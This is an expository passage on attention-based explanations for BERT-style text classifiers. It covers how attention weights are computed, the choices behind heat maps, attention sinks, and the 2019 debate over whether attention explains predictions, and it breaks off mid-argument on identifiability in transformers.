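# Attention-based explanations of text classifiers: how the methods work and how they are used on encoder models

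## How an encoder classifies text and what an attribution claims

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an e-mail. Many classifiers start from BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles, then showed that fine-tuning, a short round of further training on labelled examples, turns it into a good classifier. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor, uses the same architecture but was trained differently.

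A fine-tuned classifier returns a label and a probability but no reasons for them. To explain a prediction, people often colour the words of the text according to the model's attention weights, which are numbers the network computes for every prediction. Attention-based explanations turn these weights into a score for each word. What a score can mean depends on where the weights are in the network, so this section follows a two-word review, "not good", through the whole network to the classifier's negative label.

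### From text to label

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces that the model processes as single units. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Frequent words have their own entries, while rarer words are split into two or more pieces. In the text that Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran through BERT for *What Does BERT Look At?*, about 8% of words were split, so a score per token is nearly a score per word.

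BERT also adds special tokens, which carry no text. The [CLS] token (for "classification") goes at the start. A [SEP] token (for "separator") goes at the end, and another goes between the two texts when the input is a pair, such as a question and an answer. When software runs several texts at once, it lengthens the shorter ones with padding tokens, and a mask stops the model from attending to them. RoBERTa has other names for its special tokens, but its first token does the same job as [CLS].

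Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models. The vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text of a pair. At this point, the vector for "good" is the same whether the word before it is "not" or "very".

The encoder's layers add context to each token's vector. BERT-base has twelve of these layers. Their design comes from the transformer, a network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The word "not" can therefore affect the vector of "good" only through attention.

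The attention step consists of several attention heads working side by side. A head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. The dot product of token *i*'s query and token *j*'s key is a score for how strongly *j* should feed into *i*. With all queries stacked in a matrix Q and all keys in a matrix K, the attention matrix is

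$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *d* is the length of a key vector, 64 in BERT-base. The division is there because dot products grow with the length of the vectors: if the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance *d*. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where gradients are too small for training to work well.

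The softmax takes one row at a time, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides the results by their sum. For example, scores of 0, 0 and 1.1 become roughly 1, 1 and 3, and dividing by 5 gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Every row of A therefore sums to one, and no entry is negative. Row *i* shows how much token *i* draws from each token, including itself. Columns have no fixed sum, since many tokens can draw from the same one.

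An entry of A is an attention weight: the share that one token's vector receives when the head updates another's. More exactly, the share goes to the value vector $v_j$, and the head's output for token *i* is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Attention weights set the proportions in which the tokens' vectors are mixed. Because these vectors differ in length and direction, tokens with equal weights can contribute different amounts to the mixture.

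BERT-base has twelve heads in each layer, each with its own learned matrices. The layer joins their outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix. A residual connection then adds the token's old vector to this result, and a normalisation step rescales the sum. The residual connection preserves much of the token's own vector, but no entry of A measures how much. The feed-forward step then applies two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, again followed by a residual connection and normalisation.

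BERT is an encoder, so every token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. In a decoder such as GPT, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so nearly half of each attention matrix is zero by design. In the phrase "not good", for example, "not" can attend to "good" in an encoder but not in a decoder.

After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the [CLS] vector. Devlin and colleagues multiply this vector by a weight matrix with one row per class. This gives one score, called a logit, for each class, and a softmax converts the logits to probabilities. For example, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The *BERT* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library describes an extra step before this multiplication, in which the [CLS] vector passes through a linear layer and a tanh function.

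The class weights are the only new parameters in the original recipe, but fine-tuning also adjusts all the existing ones, including the matrices that produce the queries and keys. This is necessary because, as Devlin and colleagues note, the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

Because the label depends only on the final [CLS] vector, explanations of classifiers usually start from the [CLS] row. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) uses the [CLS] row of its own relevance matrix for this reason. The choice is well justified in the last layer, where the other rows only update vectors that the classifier discards. It is much less justified in earlier layers, because information that other tokens gather there can still reach [CLS] later.

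### An example in eighteen numbers

For example, suppose a toy classifier with two layers and one head per layer processes three tokens: [CLS], "not" and "good". It predicts the negative class. The example uses made-up numbers and omits [SEP] to stay small.

| Layer | Token whose vector the head updates | Weight on [CLS] | Weight on "not" | Weight on "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
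| 1 | "not" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | "good" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | "not" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | "good" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In layer 1, the head took 70% of its mixture for "good" from "not", so the vector that [CLS] draws on at that position in layer 2 contains a good deal of "not", together with whatever the residual connection preserved. The weight of 0.6 in the [CLS] row of layer 2 therefore applies to a position whose vector only partly represents the word "good". Someone who looked only at that row would report "good" as the main word behind a negative label, with three times the weight of "not".

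### What an attribution claims

An attribution gives each token a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ with one real number per token. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the task as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its input features. They distinguish this from interpretability, which is a property of a whole model, and from explanation, which also includes counterfactuals, rules and comparisons with other examples. For a classifier, the quantity being split is normally the logit of one chosen class.

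An attribution method is class-specific if its scores change with the class being explained. For "not good", a class-specific method could give "good" a positive score when explaining the positive logit and a negative score when explaining the negative logit. An attention row is the same for every class because the network computes it before the logits, and its entries are never negative, so it cannot mark a word that counted against the label. Most of the methods in Sarpong and Commey's survey aim for scores that account for the difference between the classifier's output on the text and its output on a neutral reference input. An attention row always sums to one, so its sum carries no information about the classifier's output.

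Giving each token a single score also presupposes what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's reasoning, and their contributions are independent of each other. They report that researchers rely on this assumption, without endorsing it themselves. Even a text as simple as "not good" casts doubt on it, because "not" changes the effect of "good". A ranking of the two words omits this interaction, however carefully it is computed. Sun also criticizes single-token scores for this reason, and studies scores for pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans.

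So two sound methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heat map presented without them is incomplete.

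### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used, and its plausibility is how well it agrees with what people think matters. Almost any reader will find an attribution that highlights "not" in "not good" plausible, but their agreement doesn't show that the model used that word.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's outputs by colouring parts of the input. It colours random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the coloured content words more convincing, rely on the model more when they see them, and do better at their task as a result. The highlights on correct outputs can look plausible, but none of the highlights are faithful, because they have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

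An attribution can also be faithful but look wrong to most readers. Suppose most of the negative reviews in a training set came from one website and mentioned its name. A classifier could learn to rely on the name, and an attribution that highlighted it would then be faithful, even though most readers would think it was a mistake. For a developer looking for faults, it would be more useful than an attribution that looked right but was unfaithful.

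Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. They also reject asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model, mostly by removing words and measuring how the prediction changes. They test plausibility by comparing the explanation with the words that human annotators marked as reasons for the label.

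Both properties come in degrees. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so it will misdescribe that computation on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Sun adds a third property, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal. The random highlighter would do rather well on utility, which is a good reason not to substitute utility for faithfulness.

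### Why attention appeals as an explanation

When they introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues suggested as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Clark and colleagues call attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning: how much one word counts when the network computes the next representation of another. That is correct for a single head in a single layer, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the word was responsible for the label.

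Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain. The network already computes them during the forward pass, the ordinary run from text to label (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability in Practice*). A gradient also requires a backward pass, and a method that removes words one at a time requires a new forward pass for each removal. In Hugging Face's library, setting one option returns the attention weights of every head in every layer along with the prediction.

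Attention weights also have a convenient form. A row of A has one non-negative number per token, and the numbers sum to one, so it looks like a finished word-by-word score and can be drawn as a heat map without further calculation. Chefer and colleagues report that people commonly use attention as a relevance score, usually taking the weights from just one layer. They consider the practice short-sighted because it ignores the value vectors and every part of the network outside attention. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that in sentiment analysis the weights can favour a neutral word such as "the" over a telling one such as "hate". Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

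A user who takes no side in that dispute still has to decide which weights to show. For a text of 128 tokens, BERT-base computes 144 128-by-128 matrices, which contain about 2.36 million attention weights in all. An attribution for the same text has 128 numbers, one for each token.

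## Reading attention weights straight from the model

The simplest attention-based explanation ignores nearly all of these weights. It takes the [CLS] row of the last layer, averages it over the heads, drops the special tokens and rescales the rest to sum to one. For a text of 128 tokens, that means reading 1,536 of BERT-base's 2.36 million weights. The score of token *j* is

$$s_j = \frac{\sum_h A^{(L,h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},\,j}}{\sum_{k \in T} \sum_h A^{(L,h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},\,k}}$$

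where *L* is the last layer, *h* runs over its heads and *T* is the set of tokens that carry text. The usual name for attention weights that serve as an attribution without further calculation is raw attention.

In the "not good" example, the [CLS] row of the last layer has weights of 0.2 on [CLS], 0.2 on "not" and 0.6 on "good". Dropping [CLS] leaves a total of 0.8, and dividing by that total gives scores of 0.25 for "not" and 0.75 for "good". The label is negative, but "good", which on its own suggests a positive label, gets three quarters of the colour.

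*Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports* (2025) applies the method in this form to TinyBERT, a small relative of BERT, on the grounds that the final layer holds the most refined and context-rich information. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the same row for classifiers that flag biased news sentences, but they warn that the method ignores how earlier layers route information and may overrate tokens that stand out only in the last layer.

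### The choices behind a heat map

The last layer is a reasonable place to look because only its [CLS] row feeds the classifier directly. Fine-tuning also changes it a lot. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) compared BERT's attention weights before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The last two layers changed most on six of the seven tasks.

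Attention in the last layer is hard to interpret because a position there no longer stands for its word. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) compares attention maps with the contributions that input tokens make to each head and finds that the contributions are much more even across the text, especially after layer 4. In an early layer, positions still mostly represent their own words, but a great deal of computation remains between that layer and the label. Averaging all the layers avoids having to choose one, but it assumes that they matter equally, which nothing in the network guarantees.

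Averaging over heads makes the same assumption about heads by counting them all equally, and there is direct evidence against it. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time by replacing their learned attention weights with equal weights for every token. On every task, disabling certain heads improved performance, with the best gain on each task ranging from 0.1 to 1.2 points.

The main alternative is to take each token's maximum over the heads. Suppose one head out of twelve puts 0.8 on "not" and the other eleven put 0.01 on it, while all twelve put 0.1 on "good". The mean ranks "good" first, at 0.10 against about 0.08. The maximum ranks "not" first, at 0.8 against 0.1. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) defines both versions and notes that they can give very different explanations. Taking the maximum treats a token as important if even one head focuses strongly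 on it, whether or not that head affects the label.

Averaging attention weights across heads loses more information when the heads differ more, and the evidence on how much they differ is mixed. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often have similar attention distributions. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) examines the heads' output vectors and finds that each head in a layer tends to specialise in a different token of the text. Both findings can be right because they come from different measurements.

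Another choice is which direction of attention to use. The [CLS] row contains the attention from [CLS] to each token, and the [CLS] column contains the attention from each token to [CLS]. *Learning to Explain* (2026) argues that a token may matter in either case and that using only one direction may discard information. It takes both from BERT's last layer, which gives 24 weights per token, and learns how to combine them. In that layer, though, the column weights cannot have influenced the label, apart from the weight of [CLS] on itself. They may still correlate with what matters, which can be enough for a trained method but is a poor reason to show them to someone as an explanation.

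*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) lists two further readings, which score a token by the mean or the maximum of its column, which holds the attention it receives from all tokens. These readings make more sense in earlier layers than in the last one. Although the toy classifier has only one head per layer, the choice of layer and reading still changes the answer. Each cell below gives the rescaled scores of "not" and "good", in that order.

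| Reading | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Average of both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From [CLS] (row) | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| To [CLS] (column) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Mean attention received | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Maximum attention received | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.52 |

"Good" comes out ahead in six cells and "not" in two, and the other four are ties.

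A real model offers far more options. Mylonas and colleagues allow a user to average the heads, multiply them or pick a single one, and to do the same with the layers, before applying one of the four readings. For BERT-base this gives (2 + 12) × (2 + 12) × 4 = 784 combinations. Also allowing the maximum over heads would bring the total to 840. The combination they found most often in the literature averages both heads and layers and then takes the [CLS] row. When they chose a combination separately for each text, these three options were the most frequent at their steps, but with shares of only 27% for averaging heads, 36% for averaging layers and 43% for the [CLS] row.

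Someone who tries a few of the many possible settings and keeps the heat map that looks most sensible has selected for plausibility and learned almost nothing about faithfulness. It is safer to choose the combination of settings before looking at any examples.

None of the 784 combinations can give a negative score, so Mylonas and colleagues also tried skipping the softmax and reading the raw dot-product scores. With the usual averages, many of the resulting explanations contained only negative numbers. The sign of a raw score means nothing by itself, because adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged. Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025) use this property in their analysis in *The Geometry of BERT*.

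BERT splits some words into pieces, so the pieces' attention weights have to be combined to score whole words. Clark and colleagues add up the attention that a word's pieces receive and average the attention that they give out, which keeps the sum of each row of the attention matrix at one. Adding favours words with many pieces. Averaging the received attention would avoid this, but the scores would no longer sum to one.

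### Where BERT's attention goes

These choices matter more because most of the attention goes to special tokens and punctuation rather than words. Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens through pre-trained BERT-base and recorded the weights of all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to [SEP]. Each segment contained two [SEP] tokens, which would have received about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. Heads in early layers often attended to [CLS] instead, and heads in deep layers to full stops and commas.

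Other heads followed position, mostly in the earlier layers. Four put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five did so on the next one. In the last layer, the [CLS] row was very broad. Its average entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, was 3.89 nats. This corresponds to equal weights on about 49 tokens, so a heat map of such a row would look almost uniformly pale.

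Those findings concern the pre-trained model. Kovaleva and colleagues examined fine-tuned classifiers and found that [SEP] received the most attention from [CLS] in the last layer on four of seven tasks, including SST-2, which consists of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. On the other three, punctuation received the most. They also looked for heads that favoured negation words such as "not" and "never", and found some on one task, QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. Even there, the weights on negation words were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP], so attention weights in these classifiers are unlikely to highlight "not" in a phrase such as "not good".

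Dropping the special tokens hides the problem. Suppose that [SEP] takes 0.90 of the [CLS] row, [CLS] itself takes 0.04, "good" takes 0.045 and "not" takes 0.015. After dropping the special tokens and rescaling, "good" and "not" score 0.75 and 0.25, the same as in the toy example. The two heat maps look identical, although the two words had 0.8 of the attention in the toy example and have only 0.06 here. Printing the discarded share beside the heat map would at least let the reader distinguish the two cases.

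Punctuation remains after the clean-up because it counts as text. Chen and colleagues report that raw attention often gives its highest weights to delimiters and function words, such as "the" and "of". A user could drop these as well, but an exclamation mark may affect a sentiment classifier's prediction, and so may "not", which appears on many lists of function words.

### Attention that contributes little

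Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, when a head's specialised function does not apply. In one head of layer 8, for instance, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also considered whether [SEP] might collect information about the whole segment for other heads to use. In that case [SEP] should attend broadly over the text, but heads processing [SEP] put more than 90% of their attention on [SEP] tokens.

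To check this, they measured how much a small change in each attention weight affects BERT's training loss. From layer 5 onward, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention have very little effect on the loss. This fits the no-op reading well, but the loss was for predicting masked words, so the result does not settle what happens in a fine-tuned classifier.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and examined an attention head linked to unusually large activations. The head often put almost all of its attention on [SEP], full stops and commas, whose value vectors were small. A large weight on a small value vector adds almost nothing to the attending token's vector, which therefore passes through the attention step nearly unchanged.

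Their explanation is that the softmax forces each row of attention weights to sum to one, so a head that has no useful update to make must still put its weight somewhere. Putting it on a token with a small value vector has little effect on the output. They tested this by pre-training BERT with a modified softmax that can output exact zeros. In the best setting, the largest activation fell from about 735 to about 20, and the model predicted masked words slightly better than with the standard softmax. This is considerably stronger evidence than the pattern in one head, because changing the supposed cause removed much of the effect.

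Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. The name became common through *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which is mainly about decoders but also reports disproportionate attention to [SEP] in most layers of BERT. *JTCSE* (2025) describes the same pattern in the deeper layers of BERT-like sentence encoders, where final punctuation sometimes takes the place of [SEP]. Su, Zhang and colleagues survey more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) and include RoBERTa among the affected models. They count a token as a sink only if it receives high attention but contributes little.

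Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue in *What are you sinking?* that sinks serve as fixed reference points against which the model can place other tokens' vectors. In BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, they describe a shift from the start token in early layers to the end token in deeper ones, which matches the earlier observations about [CLS] and [SEP]. They point out that removing sinks often harms a model's performance. But a token can be necessary to the computation without revealing which words led to the label, so a large weight on [SEP] is no use in a word-level explanation, whether sinks are idle or serve as reference points.

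Leaving [SEP] out of the heat map is therefore defensible. Leaving out [CLS] is harder to justify, because by the last layer its vector contains information from the text added over eleven layers. In the toy classifier, [CLS] gives itself a weight of 0.2 in layer 2. By then its vector already contains some of "not" and rather more of "good", so leaving it out discards that contribution. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) similarly argues that if attention to special tokens matters for a prediction, conclusions drawn only from attention between words are unwarranted.

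### Viewing heads one by one

One can also look at the heads separately instead of merging them. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, an open-source viewer that is still widely used. Its attention-head view draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to, with thicker lines for larger weights and a colour for each head. The model view shows every head (144 in BERT-base, 384 in BERT-large) as a thumbnail in a grid with one row per layer. The neuron view breaks a single weight down into the query and key components that produced it.

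The grid makes unusual heads easy to find. When the input is a pair of sentences, heads that connect one sentence to the other show a cross-hatched pattern, and Vig suggests examining these heads when a model has to detect paraphrases. Vig also found a GPT-2 head that linked "She" to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor" in a sentence mentioning both professions, which could help someone investigating gender bias. *AttentionViz* (2023) adds plots that place queries and keys together, so users can compare trends across heads.

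The display is inadequate as an explanation of a single decision. It shows which positions each head drew from, but not the value vectors or the class logits, so a user cannot see whether a bold line affected the label. With 144 patterns to choose from, a user can usually find one that fits the explanation they already had in mind. Vig concedes that the value of attention for explaining individual predictions "may be limited". Clark and colleagues set out to learn what information BERT had acquired, and they consider a head that tracks grammar worth knowing about even if a particular task doesn't always use it.

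A head's attention pattern can be easy to interpret even when the model doesn't need that head for its task. Using 473 annotated sentences, Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads in pre-trained BERT that tended to link words to their roles in a described situation, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". But disabling either head in the fine-tuned models did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks.

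They had more success when they first disabled heads to find the important ones and then inspected those heads' attention maps. They identified two heads that mattered for judging both how similar two sentences are and whether one follows from the other. Both heads gave high weights to words that appeared in both sentences, which they interpreted as a sign that the classifiers were largely comparing the sentences word by word.

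## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

A word with a large attention weight may not matter to the prediction, just as a head with a readable pattern may not matter to the model. For example, a classifier may give "waste" the largest weight in a negative film review even if the word had little effect on the label. In 2019 researchers began changing the weights and watching the output to test whether the most heavily weighted words led to the label.

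Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights can't be assumed to explain a prediction. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights should change the prediction. Neither held consistently in their experiments.

Their classifiers were much simpler than BERT. Most used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer with one head gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the output is

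$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Such a model has only one set of attention weights per text, so nobody has to choose a layer or average over heads.

### Agreement with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other scores. The gradient measures how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, and leave-one-out measures how much it changes when the word is removed. They used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings. It is 1 when two scores put all words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Each cell below gives the mean τ for the two classes of a dataset.

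| Dataset | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge notes) | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.75 |

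The last column comes from a variant that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its much higher agreement has a fairly mechanical cause. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so the gradient of the score with respect to word *t*'s input $x_t$ is

$$\sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

If the encoder uses no context, $x_t$ affects only $h_t$, and the sum has only one term, with $\alpha_t$ as a factor. In an LSTM, $x_t$ also affects the hidden states of other words, so part of its influence depends on those words' attention weights. The low correlations therefore probably reflect how far the LSTM spreads information between words.

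It is unclear how closely the scores should agree. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth, although these two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* cites *Order in the Court* (2021) for the view that agreement between explanation methods doesn't measure their quality unless the right answer is known. Kendall's τ also counts every pair of words equally, so in a long review it mostly compares words with weights close to zero. The weak correlations are a reason for suspicion, but they can't show which score is wrong.

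### Different weights, same prediction

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times per text. In one negative review, the model's output was 0.01, and the median change after shuffling was 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. In the same review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was".

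"Attention is not Explanation" searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but barely changed its output. It measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum divergence. In the diabetes task, however, changing the weights often did change the output when the model predicted diabetes, probably because a few words are nearly enough to determine the label.

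In the first version of the paper, Jain and Wallace wrote that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. In the published version, they make the weaker claim that other attention weights would have given an equivalent prediction. The change is sensible because a long review can contain several reasons that would each justify a negative label.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for replacement weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text and never showed that any trained model would produce the replacements. The search also had a lot of freedom, because an average IMDb review has 179 weights and the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter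 also saw no reason why an explanation must be the only one possible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed learned attention by training versions with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets because attention that barely improves a model's performance is a poor test case. They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points. The weights were stable on SST but varied a lot for negative cases in the diabetes task, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

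Then they trained a complete adversarial model for each remaining dataset. Its loss rewarded predictions close to those of the ordinary model and attention weights far from them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here *a* is the adversary and *b* the ordinary model. TVD is the difference between their predicted probabilities, KL is another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The adversary had to use one set of parameters for all texts.

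| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | F1, adversary | Divergence of adversary's weights | Mean change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 |

With a larger λ, the divergence on IMDb rose to 0.615 and F1 was still 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised Jain and Wallace's test, but their own stricter version largely confirmed that very different weights can accompany nearly the same predictions. They acknowledge this and say it should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention.

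But neither experiment directly shows that the original weights misdescribe the original model. Jain and Wallace kept the model fixed and gave it weights that it might never compute. Wiegreffe and Pinter used weights that a model does compute, but they had to change the model to get them. The changed model, or adversary, has different hidden states, so its weights and the original model's weights could each correctly describe the computation that produced them.

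The best evidence in favour of attention comes from another of their tests. They trained a simple network that sees each word without context and combines the words with fixed weights taken from another model. On IMDb its F1 was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and only 0.700 with an adversary's. Ordinary training evidently puts weight on words that are informative about the label. This doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words, because the adversary also predicted well, using weights that were nearly useless to the simple network.

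### Removing what received most attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their main model has one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences, and they tested only the layer over sentences. Passing this test is easier than explaining a prediction in terms of words, because the weights only have to rank the attention layer's own inputs correctly.

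Removing the most attended sentence changed the decision in about 9% of texts from Yahoo Answers, 10% of Amazon and Yelp reviews and 14% of IMDb reviews. Removing a random sentence changed it much less often, in about 2% of texts from Yahoo Answers. Removing the most attended sentence also nearly always changed the class probabilities more than removing a random one, and in most exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal attention. So the weights carry some information, but the size of a weight poorly predicts the size of its effect. Even when the most attended sentence had 0.4 more attention than the random one, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

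The low rate of changed decisions may not count against attention, because a text can contain redundant evidence. A question about sport, for example, may mention it in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one after another until the decision changed. They compared the order given by attention with three alternatives: a random order, the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and the product of gradient and weight. If the items with the highest attention weights are the ones that matter, removing a few of them should change the decision.

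Removing items in order of attention weight usually changed the prediction in fewer removals than a random order, but often took more than ordering by gradient. In all 16 models that mix context before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In ten of the 16, it needed fewer for more than half of the texts. This result is harder to dismiss than the alternative heat maps, because both orders are applied to the same model and text, and the shorter list shows that some items ranked high by attention were unnecessary.

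Context again made a large difference. Decisions changed after far fewer removals when each word's vector drew only on close neighbours, and after even fewer when it drew on no context. In the models without context, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

### From recurrent models to encoders

None of these experiments tested BERT. Serrano and Smith warn that multi-head attention and self-attention may behave differently, so the numbers above may not apply to encoder models.

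The effect of context is the finding most likely to carry over to encoder models. The results of Jain and Wallace's correlation tests and Serrano and Smith's removal tests were both less favourable to attention when a recurrent layer had mixed information from different words. In BERT-base, eleven layers have done this mixing before the last attention step, so a weight in that step should be at least as hard to trace back to a word, although these experiments don't measure how much harder.

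Equal weights did little harm to some LSTM classifiers because the recurrent layer had already supplied the context, and attention only had to combine the results. In an encoder, words affect each other's vectors only through attention, so equal weights in every head would leave the model unable to choose which words to combine, though Kovaleva and colleagues found that equal weights in a single head often do little harm.

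The shuffling test is also weaker evidence in an encoder. Shuffling the [CLS] row of one head changes one of twelve contributions to an update, which the residual connection then adds to an existing vector. The output could stay the same because most of the information reached it by another path. For the same reason, no single heat map could be a complete explanation.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) provides more recent evidence from a different kind of transformer, a language model told not to use a particular word. Where the model had a strong tendency to use the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages over heads could hide a few heads that behave differently, but a heat map made from them would look the same whether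 or not the model used the word.

### Why a head's weights are not unique

For transformers there is also a mathematical argument that does not depend on any particular dataset. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether a head's output determines its attention weights. With the value vectors of *n* tokens stacked in a matrix V, the head's output is AV, where A is the attention matrix. If a change D in the attention matrix satisfies DV = 0, then

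$$(A + D)V = AV + DV = AV$$

The rest of the network receives exactly the same input, so every logit stays the same.

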